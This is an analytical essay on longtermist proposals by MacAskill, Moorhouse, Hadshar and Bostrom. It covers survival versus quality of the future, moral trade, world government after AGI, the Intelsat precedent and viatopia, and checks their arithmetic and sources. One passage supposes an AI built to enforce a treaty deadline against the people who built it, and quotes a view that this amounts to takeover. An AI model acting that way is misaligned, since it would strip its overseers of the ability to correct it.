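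### Survival times quality

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expresses the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, *S* × *F*. *S* is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. *F* is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve.

He illustrates this with 80 percent for *S* and 10 percent for *F*, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best feasible future. Raising *S* by one percentage point increases it to 8.1 percent, while raising *F* by one point increases it to 8.8 percent, a gain eight times as large. Removing every threat to survival would add 2 points, and making the future as good as possible would add 72.

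These figures compare the size of the two problems but not how hard each is to solve. MacAskill thinks quality is probably harder to improve, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the two problems deserve roughly similar priority.

The value of *F* is also very uncertain. In *What We Owe the Future* he put it below 1 percent, but he raised it to between 5 and 10 percent because of the arguments in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of his essays with Moorhouse. If *F* were 90 percent, removing the threats to survival would add 18 points and perfecting the future only 8. Ord's strategy fits the 90 percent case better, since he expects that humanity, given enough safety and time, will mostly work out how to reach a good future.

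### The case against Maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This would be good advice if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to ideal, because only the odds of ending up in the better group would then matter. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide so neatly. For example, different groups may end up owning different parts of space, and some may use their part much better than others. The total value could then fall anywhere between worthless and ideal, and a small shift in ownership would change it slightly without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

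They give an example in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. Expected value would be 99 percent of its risk-free level without the government and 95 percent with it. Under maxipok, the government would still be the better choice because it removes the risk of extinction.

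This works as an argument against Maxipok but is weaker against world government. The government would be the better choice if the risk were above 5 percent. The example also counts only this century's risk, although the bioweapons would presumably still exist in the next. At 1 percent per century, the risk of extinction over six centuries is about 6 percent, which already exceeds the loss from the government. MacAskill and Assadi's case against the government therefore holds only if the danger passes fairly quickly or can be controlled in some less harmful way.

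A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, objects that the worst lock-ins might leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes. If so, people who follow Bostrom's rule already have reason to prevent them, and part of the dispute is about terminology. But a permanent loss of 5 percent is not such a catastrophe by anyone's definition, and it could still matter more than a small risk of extinction. MacAskill and Assadi think longtermists should work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent.

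### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible one, and "mostly great" if it has at least half. They ask readers to imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little suffering. This future could still fall far short of the best feasible one, even if nobody living in it felt that anything was wrong. Its people might own digital minds that deserve better, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. If more good lives make the world better, they might also lose nearly all the value they could have achieved by leaving the rest of the galaxy empty.

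They model this fragility by treating the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. If each factor is equally likely to take any value in that range, it averages one half, and the product of *N* factors averages 2⁻ᴺ, or about 3 percent for five factors. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a value of less than 0.07.

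The argument depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If they were added with equal weight instead, complete failure on one would reduce the maximum total by only a fifth. Multiplication is plausible for some pairs, since a vast population is worth little if its members have no conscious experience, but less so for others, such as beauty and equality.

The scale is demanding too, because Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by gambles. A future is less than half as good as the best one if a coin toss between the best one and extinction would be better than that future. They accept that, if they are right, many futures that seem wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the premises. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively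 obvious, and add that someone may hope for such a gamble and still think it wrong to take it on everyone's behalf.

### Why they don't expect agreement

Even if a mostly great future is a narrow target, humanity could hit it if nearly everyone came to see what was best and wanted to bring it about. Some readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts thought this so likely that even a global dictator would probably work out what was good and produce such a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires would start building very different worlds, just as two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten meters but may be very far apart after a hundred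 miles.

They think this holds whatever the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, they may strike most people as alien, and people may learn them without caring or avoid learning them at all. If there are none, it is hard to see why people who start from different intuitions would agree on every detail. Wealth would not necessarily make people generous either. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion.

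This counts against the long reflection, at least the version in which MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge. Compromise was his fallback then, and it became the main plan in 2025.

### A trade in galaxies

Even if only a minority come to care about what is actually best, perhaps as few as one person in a million, they could get much of what they want through moral trade. In moral trade, which Ord wrote about in 2015, parties with different values strike a bargain that leaves each better off by its own standards. For example, one person might take up recycling because another agrees to stop littering, and both then think the world has improved.

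The main example in *Convergence and Compromise* is a bargain over space. Most people want a common-sense utopia close to home, while a smaller group wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies within reach, and the majority owns 90 percent of each and the minority 10 percent. If each group divides 100 points among the galaxies according to how much it values them, the majority gives 99 to the Milky Way and 1 to all the others together, while the minority gives every galaxy a tenth of a point.

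| | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 90 | 10 |
| Majority takes the Milky Way, minority takes the other 999 | 99 | 99.9 |

Both sides get nearly everything they wanted, although the minority began with only a tenth of the resources. A dictator from the majority would have had no reason to offer this trade, because nobody else would have had anything to give in return. This is the case for dispersed power: the more people hold some of it, the more likely it is that somebody with the right values has something to trade.

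The gain comes from the two groups wanting different things. If the majority also wanted as many galaxies as possible, one side would lose every galaxy the other gained. They could then both gain only by finding a use that suited each of them, such as a society whose members are blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such uses are rare among people whose wants grow in step with their resources, and suspect that great wealth and AI advice will make such people more common.

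### Shared goods and the free rider

A later article, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), suggests a bargain that would work even then. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which only they value, or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to the shared good.

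If everyone spends their resources on themselves, each person gets 1 unit of value. If everyone funds the shared good, each person gets a thousandth of a unit from each of a million galaxies, or 1,000 units. The deal would not be worth making with fewer than a thousand owners, which is another argument for spreading power widely.

But each owner would do better still by letting the others contribute. An owner who doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit of simulations and loses only a thousandth of a unit of the shared good, for a total of about 1,001. If everyone reasons this way, each owner's total goes back to 1. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this problem, but came to think that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to contribute.

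Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while avoiding "highly fragmented governance". It prefers a government that can tax people to pay for shared goods they have voted for. It also describes how such goods could be funded without taxes. If people believe that similar minds elsewhere in the universe will probably choose as they do, each contribution is evidence of a vast number of others, and free-riding is no longer in their interest. This requires an unusual theory of rational choice, and an owner who rejects the theory can still keep the galaxy for simulations.

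A tax on galaxies would also be hard to collect. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. If he is right, a government could not easily make owners pay once they had settled. It would have to attach the tax to the property before anyone left and send along an enforcer loyal enough to collect it.

### Threats and the limits of contracts

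Bargaining can also make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. Whether he complies or refuses, the world is worse in his view than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied such threats closely, though they consider them very important.

A few threats, if carried out, could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose people spend 1 percent of all resources on the worst things they can do and the other 99 percent on the best. If bad things count as much as good ones, the result is 99 − 1 = 98 percent of the maximum. If they count a hundred times as much, the result is 99 − 100 = −1 percent, which is worse than extinction.

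Superintelligence might make ordinary bargains easier to enforce. MacAskill describes a treaty between two countries in which every military and police AI on both sides has the treaty as part of its goals, and each country can inspect the other's AI systems to confirm this. Neither country could then use force to break the treaty. Such a treaty would not require a world government, and it would address much of Assadi's worry about parties who can't bind their future selves.

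But it binds only the countries that sign, and an extortionist has good reason not to sign. Strong defenses don't help either, because Alice can carry out her threat on her own land. Someone would have to be able to stop her there without her consent. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or accepted by everyone. Existing law forbids many forms of blackmail but has never defined it in a way that covers all of them.

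The minority in the galaxy trade would also need protection from the authority that enforced the trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority might ban whatever a minority values most, as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. An elected government with the power to tax every galaxy could easily do this.

### Why power might not stay dispersed

Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that power is already unequal but still fairly widely spread. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Advanced AI could change this, because a leading project might soon be able to run millions of superintelligent systems.

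MacAskill thinks the labor of such AI systems could quickly become more than 99 percent of the economy, so whoever controlled them might control the world. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its operators want would not remove this danger. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, notes that solving it would give the operators immense power and make everyone else less necessary.

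This helps explain why the emphasis shifted. A longtermist who mainly fears extinction may accept much central control in return for safety. One who thinks that a good future depends on trade has a further reason to fear control by a few people, because those few may not include anyone with the right values. MacAskill adds that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

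### Four proposals and who would carry them out

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill responds to these concerns with proposals that he presents as unvetted. Four are meant to keep humanity's options open.

One is to prevent autocracy after AGI. Countries can do much of this alone by requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having several branches of government oversee it. It is much harder to stop any single country from dominating the rest. MacAskill wants to prevent this even if the country is a democracy, since its leaders might turn autocratic once they no longer needed their citizens as workers or soldiers. He suggests that several countries build AGI together, or that American allies use their hold on the supply of advanced chips as a bargaining tool.

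So he names who might act. But he also thinks whichever project controls superintelligence "might organically evolve into something akin to a world government", because its board would decide what the AI obeys. A joint project would spread that power among more countries, but everyone outside the project would still be subject to it.

MacAskill also wants to delay decisions about space. Governments could temporarily ban large claims, or agree on limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Ord suggested a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. MacAskill looks to treaties and to the United States, which could set a precedent, but he does not say who would stop a launch. Any enforcer would have to act fast, because he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small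 craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. He thinks the world will probably not agree to wait.

His most distinctive proposal is to make new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Major laws and institutions would lapse unless people reauthorized them after, say, twenty years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary start helped bring in countries other than the United States.

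Temporary rules suit a period in which nobody knows what the permanent ones should be. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, though a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what the good society would look like. But he concedes in a note that countries might waste enormous resources competing for influence whenever the rules came up for renewal.

A temporary institution requires coordination both to set it up and to end it. The law that creates it can include an expiry date, but MacAskill does not say who would remove a powerful institution that ignored that date. This matters because an institution can gradually entrench itself until it is permanent, which MacAskill calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If a government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in its first term and halves that chance in each later term, its chance of never losing power is about 81 percent. The same arithmetic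 that gave humanity a good chance of surviving forever in Ord's example of falling risk here favors the regime.

The last of the four is to slow the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. MacAskill says this would require cooperation, chiefly between the United States and China. Each would prefer that both go slowly but fears that the other will race ahead. He is somewhat hopeful because leaders who are already on top have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months, and because each side's spies would probably notice if the other sped up. The two countries could then repeatedly punish cheating and return to cooperation.

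This works only if each country has time to respond when the other cheats. MacAskill also says that progress at its peak could be so fast that a country that cheated might overtake its rival before being caught. Retaliation would then come too late, so the two countries would need inspectors who could halt the work themselves. His alternatives avoid this problem by giving one country, one coalition or one joint project a large lead. China might let the United States go first in exchange for a guaranteed share of the benefits and respect for its sovereignty, since getting most of a huge gain is better than gambling on getting all of it. But China would have to trust a promise that the United States could soon break without fear of the consequences, and MacAskill acknowledges that giving one party such a lead makes autocracy more likely.

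### Many owners under one law

The 2025 essays give new answers to two of the four questions about a singleton. They propose that as many people as possible should share in decisions at the top, and that any new arrangement should expire unless those people renew it. On both points, MacAskill has moved a long way from the idea of a permanent authority with general powers.

MacAskill still needs an agency that can bind everyone and stop rivals from arising. A country that seized the solar system's energy could outgrow all the others, and a single extortionist could spoil a future full of fair trades. Voluntary treaties would not stop either, and defensive technology would not stop the extortionist. MacAskill names possible participants for most of his proposals but no one who could compel an outsider, so these essays implicitly retain the singleton. Forethought's 2026 article reframes the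 singleton more openly. A government that can tax every owner of a galaxy, and that no owner can leave, has both of the powers Bostrom ascribes to a singleton, however many people elect it.

Moral trade and temporary institutions are also in tension. In the galaxy trade, the minority gives up its share of the Milky Way in exchange for a claim on 999 galaxies that it may need millions of years to reach. An enforcer whose mandate expires after twenty years cannot guarantee that claim, and the majority could reopen the bargain at every renewal.

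## An interim world government run by a coalition of democracies

MacAskill returned to world government, this time by name, in *AGI and World Government* (January 2026), a short Forethought note he wrote with Rose Hadshar. They develop his earlier remark that a project controlling superintelligence might grow into something like a world government, explaining how this could happen and which features they would want the project to have if it did.

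They call the note work in progress, from a line of research they don't currently plan to pursue, and say they hold its recommendations weakly. They claim only that the prospect of a world government makes certain features more desirable, not that those features are best all things considered. For example, putting governments in charge of AGI might concentrate power further, since governments face fewer checks than companies do.

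### From the first AGI to a world government

If the builders of the first AGI know how to make it obey someone, they have to decide whom it will obey. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would make the final decision wherever the AI's written principles were unclear and could change those principles. The board would then control the AGI and any systems the project built later.

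If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that it could automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence or claiming space. It would then be a de facto world government. Nobody could force it to give power back, though it could choose to, for instance by publishing its models.

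Whether the project would become a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. Nobody knows these things, and MacAskill and Hadshar say only that they can't rule out the extreme case. That possibility is a good reason to prepare for a world government, though a weaker reason to expect one. Other countries might act before the project's lead became overwhelming. They could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips, until the project shared its models.

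Of the three kinds of project, one run by a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government is stronger and can monitor or seize it. A government project has no stronger authority above it at home. A coalition of governments is even harder for outsiders to stop, since it has more military power, may include the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer adversaries outside. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition, the kind of project they would want if a world government were coming, even though it makes one more likely.

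Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of becoming a world government and a 50 percent chance of turning autocratic if it does, while the figures for a coalition are 40 and 10 percent. The risk of a global autocracy is then 5 percent with the company and 4 percent with the coalition. If the coalition's chance of becoming a world government were 60 percent, its risk would be 6 percent and the company would be safer. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to act on the note has to make a comparison like this.

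### The project they would want

MacAskill and Hadshar would put governments in charge because corporate boards aren't designed to hold political power. A company's AGI might obey its chief executive or a few large shareholders. They also expect a government would eventually take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without involving its allies.

Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* favors a coalition of several governments because any one of them might turn authoritarian. A footnote in the forum version supposes that a democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If *n* countries would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all their leaders try is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 percent for four countries.

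The calculation assumes that each leader would turn authoritarian independently of the others. If there is a 5 percent chance that a war or a new method of propaganda does this to all of them at once, the risk can't fall below 5 percent however many countries join. Ebenezer Dukakis raised a similar worry in a comment on MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), pointing out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so national politics might merge into one global contest with a single point of failure. He would rather design global governance to survive many failures at once.

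The coalition's terms would be temporary, so that people could design permanent ones with AI's help. MacAskill had already proposed this approach for new global institutions in general. Each country's votes would be fixed, because AGI might allow very fast population growth, and under one person, one vote the fastest-growing country could take over. MacAskill had earlier suggested limiting populations to address this problem, and fixed votes solve part of it without anyone having to police births. Votes would also be weighted, because with one vote per country about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed weights become unfair as populations change.

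Finally, countries outside the project would share its benefits and receive credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centers.

### Representation in powers of ten

MacAskill and Hadshar would admit only democracies to the coalition, partly because they doubt that the United States would give up enough power to allow a global vote. They also argue that including everyone would add little, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

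The arithmetic is right. The proposal's eight likely members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have roughly 750 million people, slightly less than a tenth of the world's population.

Comparing group sizes in powers of ten makes some sense if the aim is moral diversity. According to the essays on better futures, as few as one person in a million might care about what is actually best. The coalition would then contain about 750 such people, compared with 8,000 in the whole world, and either number might be enough to start trading. A dictator would have a one-in-a-million chance of being such a person. But this assumes that good moral views are spread evenly, and the people of eight rich allied countries are not a random sample of humanity. If an important insight were common only in some tradition of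 South Asia or West Africa, the coalition might contain very few people who held it.

The measure also gives strange results. Replacing a dictator with a committee of a hundred generals counts as a gain of two orders of magnitude, twice the gain from extending representation from the coalition to the rest of the world. Giving women the vote roughly doubled the electorate, which counts as a gain of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. People want a vote partly to protect themselves from whoever governs them, and the nine-tenths of humanity outside the coalition would want that protection even if including them added no moral diversity.

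How widely power would be shared also depends on whom one counts, because governments would cast the votes and citizens would have influence only through them. If the leaders of all eight countries turned autocratic after AGI, a danger MacAskill had already raised, eight people would be in charge, less than an order of magnitude better than a dictatorship.

MacAskill and Hadshar add that most beings with moral status are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent. This is a reason to find a way to represent them, but it doesn't make including people who could vote today any less important.

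### Where the 64 percent comes from

Their most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. They say only 31 percent approved in the likely member countries.

The source is evidently Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports interviews from 2023. The question and the countries match, except that MacAskill and Hadshar's list leaves out the United States and Australia. Pew counted everyone who approved of military rule, a strong leader who can decide without interference from parliament or the courts, or both.

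Pew's article does not give a figure of 64 percent. It gives a median of 31 percent for all 24 countries, which is the number MacAskill and Hadshar give for the likely members alone. They may have weighted the results by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the surveyed countries, and 85 percent of Indians approved of one of the systems, so the other countries would need to average about 49 percent for the total to reach 64. That is plausible, and the match between the two 31 percent figures could then be a coincidence. But MacAskill and Hadshar don't explain their calculation, and 64 percent is far from typical of the surveyed countries, about half of which were at 31 percent or below.

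The survey partly supports them, because support for these systems was generally higher in middle-income countries than in rich ones. But the United States, which would dominate the coalition, does not look especially safe. According to VOA, 26 percent of Americans approved of a strong leader and 15 percent of military rule, more than in half of the other countries. Approving of these systems is also very different from wanting to abolish democracy. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve democracy, at least 1 percent suggested a nondemocratic system only in Greece, Israel and Spain. The results might justify admitting countries one at a time, according to how well their courts and elections work, but they don't show that a vote of all humanity would choose a dictator.

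### A draft treaty

In a companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively thinks that an international project is feasible and desirable, and that most of its benefits would come from having a monopoly on AGI and keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He drafts a treaty to make the idea concrete, but expects many of its details to be wrong.

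New Zealand joins the eight likely members as a founder. The United States holds 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders hold 15 percent between them. The treaty reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing, and other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 percent. Countries vote in proportion to their equity, and companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In the model with *n* countries, *n* would then be one, and the risk would return to 20 percent.

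Major decisions, including those on the AI's basic principles, the release of models, enforcement and changes to the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together have 67 percent of the votes, which is barely enough. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percentage points would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of them, or 67.5 percent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Under MacAskill's summary of the plan, it would still need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition. The omission is probably a slip, but as drafted, the treaty would allow one country to postpone the treaty's end date without any other country's agreement.

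The physical safeguards are stronger. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to data center kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted models, and two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them. These measures would work only if nobody obtained a complete copy of the models. A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* doubted that a project shared among several countries could keep its technology from spreading.

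To stay in good standing, countries outside the coalition would also have to refrain from attacking members and get permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations. In return, they would receive a share of the profits, limited access to the AI and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Before AGI, a large country might accept that penalty and carry on. Afterward, the project might be able to stop it by force, and outsiders would have to rely on the people who controlled the AI to keep the promise about sovereignty.

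### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Intelsat is MacAskill and Hadshar's main evidence that a dominant country will accept temporary terms. According to their *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the United States could have built the satellite network alone. But it wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and it needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It started with about 60 percent of the votes, though important decisions also required some support from allies. In return for this early control, the United States committed to negotiating permanent terms later.

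The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and transferred management from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat itself. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey 1985), Washburn, the chief American negotiator, said Comsat gave way because its managers saw the membership growing quickly, from 69 countries to 79 during the talks alone. They expected other countries' use of the system to grow faster than America's, which would shrink Comsat's share in any case.

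The interim terms had no real expiry date. The 1964 treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set January 1970 as the target for permanent terms but kept the interim ones in force until new ones replaced them. The new terms took effect three years late, after 27 months of talks. If the talks had failed, American control would have continued.

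Intelsat, in which the United States gave up its majority, was also much less powerful than a world government. Members could leave the interim agreement on three months' notice, and the Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971. Under the permanent terms, a country that wanted its own regional satellites had to consult Intelsat but could ignore its advice without penalty.

### Who would make the project stand down

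MacAskill's draft requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In a large intelligence explosion, five years could be more than enough time to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The interim terms would then expire when the project was strongest, whereas in 1964 the Americans expected their lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States may refuse such a bargain if it expects its dominance to grow. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce a commitment against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

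The founders could try to build the deadline into the AI by giving it principles that tell it to stop obeying the interim board on a certain date and obey the agreed successor instead. But the board can normally change those principles. For the deadline to hold, the founders would have to take away that power and trust the AI to enforce the date against the people who built it. One reader on LessWrong argued that an AI whose goals include resisting anything that would overthrow human rule has already taken over. That seems too strong for an AI that only enforces a date, but such an AI would still have power over its own government.

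The kill switches would give the smaller founders some leverage in the first months. They would become harder to use as the AI took over more of the economy, because shutting down the data centers would also shut down factories, hospitals and much else in the founders' own countries.

The rule for what happens if the founders can't agree on a successor also matters, because each option gives someone a reason to let the talks fail. If the old terms continue, as they did with Intelsat, the country with the most power under them can wait. If the project ends, nobody has clear authority over superintelligence, and the race may start again.

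The United Nations is a less encouraging precedent than Intelsat. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough study by van der Merwe and Hadshar based on 20 hours of work, tentatively concludes that a veto for the permanent members of the Security Council was close to inevitable. The veto also covers amendments to the Charter, so those members have never had to give it up. An AGI project whose largest member can block any change could easily end up in the same position.

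It would be safer to settle the permanent terms before anyone becomes dominant. Under another proposal in Forethought's series, the United States would pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed certain thresholds, and would convene other countries to draft treaties. The timing is right, but one month is very short compared with the 27 months Intelsat's members needed to agree about satellites.

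### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom, who introduced the concept of the singleton, recently proposed a model less like a singleton. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies, regulated by their home government and open to investors worldwide. Foreign governments, including rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Bostrom presents this as a modest change from the current situation and does not claim great confidence in it.

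He argues that property law is better tested than any new treaty, and that investors everywhere would have a reason to defend the company's independence. Rivals might also race less hard if they owned part of the leader. He compares his plan with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, and at 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any. The same method gives about 0.91 for equal stakes among the 750 million people of MacAskill and Hadshar's coalition, which is about as unequal as world stock ownership. Giving the United States most of the votes would make the coalition less equal.

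In the LessWrong discussion of *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, one reader objected that the plan would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had increased existential risk. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating wealth earned under the existing rules, but that governments could tax very large gains more heavily. He also described a "dual veto", in which both the company and its home government would have to approve the company's actions.

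The two plans differ most over whether a government should be able to take control of the company. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is unlikely to become a world government because its own government can seize it. Bostrom wants to make seizure as difficult and unattractive as possible, while leaving the government free to regulate the company or halt its work. If AI improves gradually, dividing power like this looks safer than giving all of it to governments. In a fast intelligence explosion, the regulator might have only days to act, and Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow. He proposes involving officials much more closely in the company, in the extreme case as partners, which would make it more like a government project.

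Bostrom admits that selling shares would not prevent competing projects. The United States could license only one company at home and press other countries to ban theirs, but he takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He intends the plan for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes people will find it easier afterward to see what kind of government they need.

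### An authority that outlasts its terms

When Bostrom wrote in mid-2025, no international body ran a frontier AGI project, and no national government was publicly known to run one. In late 2026, private companies still build the leading models. MacAskill's treaty is a researcher's draft, and there is no public sign that any government has taken up his plan or Bostrom's, though governments could be negotiating or working in secret.

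MacAskill and Hadshar's project could bind outsiders and prevent rivals once it had a decisive strategic advantage, and they say openly that it would be a world government. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis was a forecast, and *AGI and World Government* is mainly a conditional one, but the companion note recommends a monopoly on AGI. The note therefore reframes the singleton, keeping the need for a single authority but changing who runs it and for how long. Bostrom's plan with several companies is closer to a retreat from the singleton, at least until superintelligence arrives, because nothing in the plan would stop a country from building its own.

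The time limit on MacAskill and Hadshar's interim project applies only to the founders' votes and the rules under which they govern, which a permanent arrangement would replace. After the interim terms ended, somebody would still control the superintelligence, and countries that had never joined would still be unable to build their own.

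## Viatopia: a waystation with no named governor

MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) appeared in January, the same month as his note on an interim world government, but leaves open who would govern. He complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence although almost nobody has described a good society that could follow it. He suggests aiming for "viatopia" ("by way of this place"), a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He thinks humanity can work out what would put it in a good position without knowing its destination, just as a teenager with no idea what to do in life can be fairly sure that a good education will help, and lost hikers can make for higher ground before they know where they are going.

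### Half of the best feasible outcome

In a note, MacAskill defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so there is only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. A highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign these probabilities.

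Some invented societies show how the definition works, counting extinction as zero.

| Society's prospects | Expected value, as a share of the best | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of the best outcome, otherwise extinction | 60% | Yes |
| Certain to get 45% of the best | 45% | No |
| Certain to get 50% of the best, and no more | 50% | Yes |
| 99% chance of the best, 1% chance of something fifty times as bad as the best is good | 49% | No |

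The third society qualifies even though it will never reach a near-best future, which MacAskill elsewhere defines as one at least 90 percent as good as the best. The first is a gamble that many people would refuse. For those who don't think value can be measured this way, MacAskill offers another definition, in which a viatopia has a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The first society would not meet this definition.

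The present world falls far short of both standards. On MacAskill's figures in *Better Futures*, its expected value is 8 percent of the best, and removing every threat to survival would raise that to only 10 percent. Existential security alone would therefore not make a viatopia.

MacAskill also counts the whole history of a society as part of its outcome. Someone who thinks that no future can be near-best if a dictator, even a benevolent one, seized power to bring it about can therefore deny that the dictatorship is a viatopia. But someone who cares only about results and gives the dictator a 60 percent chance of producing the best outcome would have to call it one. Almost any form of government could satisfy the definition, because it depends on where a society is likely to end up.

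### Utopias, repairs and the long reflection

Utopians decide what an ideal society would be and head straight for it. MacAskill thinks this has gone badly since Plato's *Republic*, because each generation has been confident about its ideal and wrong in ways its descendants found obvious. The opposite approach is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, without a grand vision. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but doubts that people can use it to set priorities when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once.

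A reader asked when protopians and viatopians would act differently. MacAskill gave an example in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that February. A protopian might rush AI forward to end disease and poverty, while a viatopian might accept a delay to avoid getting stuck in a terrible future. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that an AI that might soon kill everyone is an urgent problem for protopians too. The two approaches therefore differ mainly over dangers that would do most of their harm much later.

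David Mathers, another reader, asked why people who are bad at designing utopias should be any better at designing viatopias. The teenager's education is a fair answer for things like knowledge and wealth, which help with almost any plan. It is less convincing for institutions, because the *Republic*'s proposals for who should rule and how to train them are among the parts that look most dystopian now.

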